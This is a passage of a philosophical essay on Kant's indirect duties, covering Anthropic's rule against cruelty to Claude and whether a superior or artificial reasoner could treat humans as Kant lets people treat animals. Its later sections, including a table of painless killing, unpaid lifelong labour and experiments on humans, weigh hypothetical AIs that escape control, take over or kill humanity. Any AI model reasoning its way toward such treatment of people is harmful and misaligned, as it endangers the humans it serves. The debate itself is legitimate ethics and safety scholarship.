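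Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill report evidence for part of this worry in *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025). They presented participants with artificial agents that varied in how capable of social and emotional behaviour they seemed. Participants who saw emotionally capable agents thought of them as more humanlike, and then thought of actual people as less human. They also became more willing to accept poor treatment of employees. Kim and McGill attribute this to assimilation, in which people's idea of a being with a mind shifts towards machines when a machine seems to have one.

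If this is right, the Kantian argument can lead to opposite recommendations. A duty to protect our sympathy would require us not to torment a lifelike robot, but it might also require us not to think of the robot as nearly human. People can follow both recommendations by leaving the robot alone without treating it as a friend. This would be harder for manufacturers of companion robots, who sell their products by encouraging attachment.

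### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced changes to its *Usage Policy* in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. The new version forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company says the ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt.

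The rule may be Kantian, but the policy gives no reason for it, and a rule is Kantian only if the reason for it concerns the user. The reference to "needless" cruelty does resemble Kant's condemnation of wanton destruction and of painful experiments that people could do without. The rule also appears in the same list as bans on bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals.

The nearest thing to one comes from an earlier measure, Claude's ability to end abusive conversations. SmarterArticles reports that Anthropic says the rule fits with this ability, which will remain the main means of enforcement. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says that the company developed the ability "primarily as part of our exploratory work on potential AI welfare", and that it is also relevant to safeguards and to alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Anthropic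 says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and presents the feature as an easy precaution in case they can fare well or badly.

Anthropic's stated reasons therefore mainly concern the model and do not include the risk that abuse might harden the user. The rule is best understood as a precaution for beings that might have direct moral standing, which is not the kind of reason Kant gave.

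Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services company, gives a reason closer to Kant's. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) quotes him calling consciousness "a trap". He prefers to think of AI systems as a mirror that reflects what people put into them, and says this is reason enough for the ban. The article also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who holds that AIs do not feel or suffer and that giving them moral protections would be "a recipe for disaster". A Kantian could accept that AIs feel nothing and still tell users not to be cruel to them, since the users' duty would be to themselves. But he would need evidence that cruelty to AIs carries over to how people treat each other, and that evidence is still missing.

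The two justifications also apply to different conduct. Suppose a user writes a program that sends Claude thousands of insults overnight and never reads the replies. If models can suffer, this may be as bad as typing the insults by hand, but the user sees little suffering that could harden him. Another user might spend every evening tormenting a simple chatbot that only repeats prewritten pleas. Concern for the chatbot's welfare gives him almost no reason to stop, but Kant's argument applies to him in full if its psychology is right.

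## Whether a superior reasoner could have only indirect duties regarding humans

Kant lets people use animals because animals lack reason, but he denies that a being with far more reason than ours may use people in the same way. The denial appears in the same passage where he describes the first man claiming the sheep's fleece. Kant thought about such beings from his twenties and thirties into old age.

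### Kant on higher beings

Kant ended an early book about the origin of the solar system, *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), with speculations about life on other planets. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Kantian SciFi*, he holds that thinking beings have quicker minds and clearer concepts the farther they live from the sun. He places humans in the middle, and says that the thought of the creatures on Jupiter and Saturn may make them feel envious and inferior. Kant also quotes lines by Alexander Pope in which superior beings show off a Newton as people show off an ape.

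Kant still believed in inhabited planets when he wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he says he would bet everything he has that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants (A825/B853). But in his mature ethics, a better mind does not give anyone a higher moral rank.

He says so most directly in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, just after the first man's speech to the sheep. The passage, translated into Portuguese in *Começo conjetural da história humana* (2009), says that the man has now become the equal of all rational beings, whatever their rank. Higher beings may surpass him beyond comparison in natural gifts, but this gives them no right to treat him as they please. Kant cites Genesis 3:22, where God says that the man has become "like one of us". Kant bases this equality on the man's claim to be an end in himself, not on reason considered merely as a tool for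 satisfying needs.

Korsgaard finds it haunting that Kant has Adam address the sheep, as if the two could still talk to each other. If a higher being made the same speech to Adam about Adam's skin, Adam could reply that he is an end in himself and that the higher being has no right to it. The sheep cannot make this reply, and for Kant that is why Adam's speech is acceptable and the higher being's is not.

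In section 11 of the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:434–435), Kant explains why cleverness does not affect dignity. Considered as a part of nature, a human being is an animal of little importance and has a price, like other animals. His understanding only raises that price. Considered as a person, he is above all price and may count himself the equal of every other rational being in the world. Kant says that nobody has a duty to feel humble in comparison with any finite being, even a seraph, the highest kind of angel. On this account, a being that could do a mathematician's life's work in a second would have a far higher price than the mathematician but the same dignity.

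The weaker party also has a duty to uphold equality. Kant warns in section 12 that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when people tread on him. A man who grovelled before a superior being in the hope of favours would violate a duty to himself, even if this pleased the being.

Kant's argument in section 16 concerns who can put whom under obligation. A human being meets both of its conditions, since he is a person and a superior being can meet him in experience. If that being is subject to the moral law at all, it therefore owes him direct duties. It must not deceive him, and it wrongs him if it breaks a promise to him. Kant is not ranking beings by value, which Korsgaard compares to treating a human being as a Ming vase and an animal as a cheap wine glass. If he were, a superior being could claim to be more valuable than a human.

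### A status above persons

A superior reasoner might object that Kant set the boundary for direct duties just below his own kind. According to the blog marieljohn (2010), Robert Nozick asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as most people think we stand to animals, and he distinguishes three statuses that such a hierarchy might contain.

- Nobody may sacrifice a being of the highest status for the sake of any other.
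- Others may sacrifice a being of the middle status, but only for the sake of beings above it.
- Others may sacrifice a being of the lowest status for the sake of its equals as well as its superiors.

Most people would give humans the highest status, but nothing in ordinary life would show it if humans had only the middle one. Both statuses forbid people to sacrifice one another, and they differ only if a higher being appears.

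Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the same book, also describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It permits sacrificing an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss, but protects people with strict limits that no such benefit can override. Nozick thinks this position gives animals too little. A superior being could adopt the same position toward humans, applying Kantianism to itself and utilitarianism to us.

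The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to worries of this kind in 2009, in a debate about people who might use drugs or genetic engineering to enhance their minds. He holds that personhood is a threshold, and that everyone who can be accountable for reasons has the same moral status, however far beyond the threshold they are. Enhanced people might be more admirable than the rest of us without having a higher moral status. Kant makes a similar distinction in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:76–77), where he says that his spirit bows before a humble man of more upright character than his own, but does not suggest that this man has more rights.

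Buchanan's critics find the threshold suspicious because accountability comes in degrees. They object that a slight decline in abilities would greatly lower the moral status of a being just above the threshold, while even a thousandfold increase would not raise it. DeGrazia (2012), in *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status*, argues that anyone who accepts a threshold between sentient animals and persons should accept that there could be another between persons and "post-persons". Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further, arguing that a view based on respect commits us to giving radically enhanced people a higher status.

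It is hard to say what the higher threshold would consist of, but this may not count against it. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2013) points out that a being that lacks the capacity for some status cannot adequately describe that capacity. A sheep has no idea what it would be to act on a principle. Agar argues by induction that there are probably statuses above ours that we cannot describe either. Kant admits a similar limitation. Clark notes in *Kant's Aliens* that Kant says in the *Anthropology* that we cannot imagine a rational being in anything except human form. Kant also thinks we cannot say what is distinctive about our own species, because we know no other rational species to compare it with.

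A Kantian can grant that a superior reasoner may have capacities that humans lack. Kant drew the line for direct duties at the ability a being needs to bind others and be bound, not at the highest ability he knew of. A human can accept a superior being's promise, insist that it keep the promise, or release it from the promise, whereas a sheep can do none of these things. Superior beings might also enter into obligations with one another that no human could understand, but it would not follow that they owed humans any less.

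This reply works as long as the superior beings' duties to each other do not conflict with their duties to us. Jeff McMahan had already asked in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) whether beings with higher capacities would be more inviolable than we are. Agar fears that post-persons would be morally justified in sacrificing ordinary people in emergencies, and even for "supreme opportunities", which are chances of a significant benefit to themselves. Kant would reject this because dignity has no equivalent, so no gain to anybody could make up for the loss of the woman's life. But he leaves latitude in the duty to help, so a superior being with room for one more in its lifeboat could probably choose one of its own kind, as a father may choose his daughter over a stranger.

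Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, rejects Buchanan's answer and argues instead that even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse, since the enhanced would be more immune. This bears on whether anyone should object to creating enhanced beings, but it would be little comfort to the woman they were about to sacrifice.

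DeGrazia tentatively proposes giving up levels of moral status. All sentient beings would have moral status, and we would treat them differently only where their interests and capacities differ in relevant ways. A superior being would then have to take human interests seriously, but people would also have to take the interests of pigs seriously.

But equal attention to interests could also put humans at risk. Nozick imagines *utility monsters*, who gain much more from any sacrifice than their victims lose, and he observes that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. DeGrazia's proposal need not be utilitarian, but anyone who adopts it needs some further way to protect people from a being with vastly larger interests. Kant's threshold already protects people in this way, but it leaves out animals such as pigs.

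### Doubts about human reason

A superior reasoner might accept that every person can place it under obligation but doubt that humans are persons. For example, it might predict human behaviour so well that our choices looked to it like mechanical responses to outside forces.

Kant thought that freedom is compatible with perfect prediction. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:99), he says that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. In his view, natural causes explain the conduct we observe, while freedom belongs to the man as he is in himself. Many philosophers find this doctrine obscure. If it is right, a superior being cannot conclude that humans lack practical reason just because it predicts their conduct successfully.

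Kant's doctrine also makes it hard for humans to prove that they can act from duty, because his evidence is a person's own awareness of duty. He describes a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false testimony against an honest person (5:30). The threatened man may not know whether he would refuse, but he sees that he could, because he is aware that he ought to. An outsider has only the man's word for this. The superior being might regard human talk about duty as the product of an elaborate instinct, much as Kant regards the beaver's dam.

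Kant's inference from behaviour to feeling works only among living beings, so a reasoner that was not alive also could not use it to establish even that people feel pain. It could argue from its own case only if it already counted humans as fellow rational beings, which is the point in doubt.

But the being would have to be certain that humans were just clever animals before it could use them as it liked. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:185–186), Kant says that we must not risk an action that may be wrong, and that it isn't enough to think it probably permissible. So a hunter who sees something moving behind a hedge may not shoot just because it is probably a deer.

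This rule is awkward for Kant's position on animals. Kahn warns that people profit from thinking animals irrational, and a superior being would profit in the same way from thinking us irrational. If the being must be certain that people lack practical reason before putting them to work, we must be as certain about apes before caging them. Anyone who seriously doubts that apes lack practical reason would have to give up much of what section 17 permits. Kant could consistently permit it only because he had no such doubt.

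### What humans could expect as analogues

If the superior being became wrongly certain that humans merely resemble persons, it would still be a person with duties to itself and to its own kind. It would therefore treat humans as Kant tells us to treat animals.

| Kant's rule about animals | What the being would think it may do to humans | What it would think it must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| People may kill them quickly and without pain | Kill them painlessly in their sleep at any age | A painful death |
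| People may make them work within their strength | Keep them at work all their lives without pay | Exhausting them |
| People may carry out painful experiments for a good purpose if there is no other way | Infect them with a disease to find a cure for its own kind | Unnecessary pain and idle curiosity |
| People should be grateful for long service | Use and discard those who have not served it | Discarding an old servant |

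These rules would also permit some practices Kant never considered. Nozick asks whether it would be acceptable to breed contented "natural slaves", and whether people did this when they domesticated animals. A superior being could breed humans who enjoyed carrying stones all day. These humans would be neither in pain nor overworked, so Kant's limits on cruelty and labour would not apply.

If someone protested, the being might say that these humans owed it their existence and were better off than if it had never bred them. Nozick considers the same defence of eating meat and rejects it by imagining parents who have an extra child in order to eat it at the age of three. The child would not otherwise have existed, but once it exists it has claims even against the people who made it. Nozick thinks that animals may have such claims too, though weaker ones. A being that regarded humans as analogues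 would deny that they had any claims, so Nozick's argument would not persuade it.

How far the limits in the right-hand column protect humans depends on the being's psychology. On the causal reading of section 17, a reasoner that had never felt sympathy would have none to lose by torturing a human. Kant also ties the duty to use sympathy to our animal nature, so he would have trouble extending that duty to a mind that was not an animal's.

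Humans might not be safe even with a superior reasoner that felt sympathy. Its sympathy might extend only to its own kind, so that human screams affected it no more than a lobster affects a cook. Or it might hear the screams but keep them from affecting how it treated its equals. Nozick's doubt about whether cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people is stronger here, since a superior reasoner could presumably separate its treatment of the two groups better than any butcher could. If it had no equals, its callousness towards humans could not lead it to mistreat them, and it would be in the same position as the castaway with his goats.

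A being that could store and restore its own states of mind could torture a man, then return to the mind it had before and be as gentle as ever. Kant could reply that it still violated its duty while its sympathy was wearing away. But the damage to its sympathy would be slight and temporary, and this seems a ridiculous way to measure what happened to the man.

On the expressive reading, such tricks make no difference, because the being would show contempt for its own rational nature during the torture even if it felt no sympathy and later forgot what it had done. But that reading probably requires the man's pain to count as a reason against torturing him. If so, humans have some protection that does not depend on the being's feelings, although the being may still owe the duty only to itself.

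A Kantian can fairly say that none of this refutes Kant, because humans are persons, and a being that treated them as analogues would be making a mistake that Kant does not make about pigs. Still, the rules in the table are not all appalling for the same reason. Lifelong forced labour is appalling largely because it overrides people's own plans, and a pig has no plans in Kant's sense. Infecting a baby with a painful disease would be just as appalling, even though the baby has no such plans yet either. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on Kant's permission for painful experiments than on his permission to make animals work.

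### A being with rights and no duties

Instead of demoting humans, a superior being might claim the place that Kant's table at 6:241 reserves for God, who has rights but no duties. But unlike God, a being that arrived in a spaceship, or that people had built, would be an object of experience and would need energy, materials and time to act. It would be finite, and Kant's statement of equality in section 11 applies to every finite rational being.

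Kant allows that a finite being might have no duties. At 6:383 he mentions finite *holy* beings, whom nothing could tempt to do wrong. "Ought" makes sense only for someone who might do otherwise, so a holy being is under no commands (4:414). But it would have no duties only because it would always do what duty requires of others anyway. It would keep a promise to a child, for example, without feeling that it had to. Kant also says that nobody, "not even God", may use a human being merely as a means (5:131). A superior being that claimed to have no duties but used people this way would therefore not be holy.

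### Intelligence without practical reason

The remaining possibility is that the being is brilliant at everything except morality. Kant allows for this in a footnote in the *Religion* (6:26), where he says that having reason does not by itself show that a being can act from the moral law. The most rational being in the world might take its goals from its inclinations and calculate very carefully how to achieve them, without ever suspecting that a moral law exists.

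In Kant's vocabulary this being would be a thing, like a dog or a stone. It could have no duties to humans or to itself, so it would not even have indirect duties regarding humans, like those people have regarding a carter's horse. It could kill everyone on Earth without doing wrong, as a flood could. But those who built or released it would be persons, and other people could hold them responsible for exposing everyone to a power that no moral claim could restrain.

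Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how likely this combination is. Schoenecker, in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings* (2022), argues that a machine could never have practical reason. In Kant's theory we recognise the authority of the moral law partly through feeling, and Kant says at 6:400 that a person without moral feeling would be morally dead. Schoenecker concludes that a computer, which feels nothing, cannot be a moral agent however well it reasons about ethics. A Kantian who thinks machines might come to have feelings could reject the premise that computers feel nothing.

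Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon are more hopeful about reflection. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) they criticise the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. They argue that people who fear a takeover by a superintelligent machine use "intelligence" in two senses. The machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in choosing means to a goal. A generally intelligent machine could consider whether its goals were worth pursuing. This resembles Korsgaard's account of reason as the ability to ask whether an inclination gives us a good reason to act. But a machine that asked the question might answer it selfishly, as many people do.

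Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a machine could come to give itself its own law. He holds that an agent may revise its goals as its understanding of the world develops. Many writers assume instead that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. If Totschnig is right, a machine that started out indifferent to people might come to respect them. A considerate machine could also stop being considerate, unless something in reason itself favours respect.

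Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, had already answered Kantians in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, a system could lack whatever part of rationality produces moral motivation and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Kant's footnote describes such an agent, which supports Bostrom's point. Müller and Cannon might say that an agent with this gap would be too limited to take over the world, but it is not obvious why, since a general can plan a brilliant campaign without asking whether the war is just.

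In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers raised the possibility that, if Kant is right that immorality is a failure of reason, machines that rapidly became more rational might become more moral at the same rate. This would be good for humans only if the machines also recognised them as persons. A perfectly conscientious Kantian machine that took humans for clever animals would believe it was permitted to kill them quickly and painlessly.
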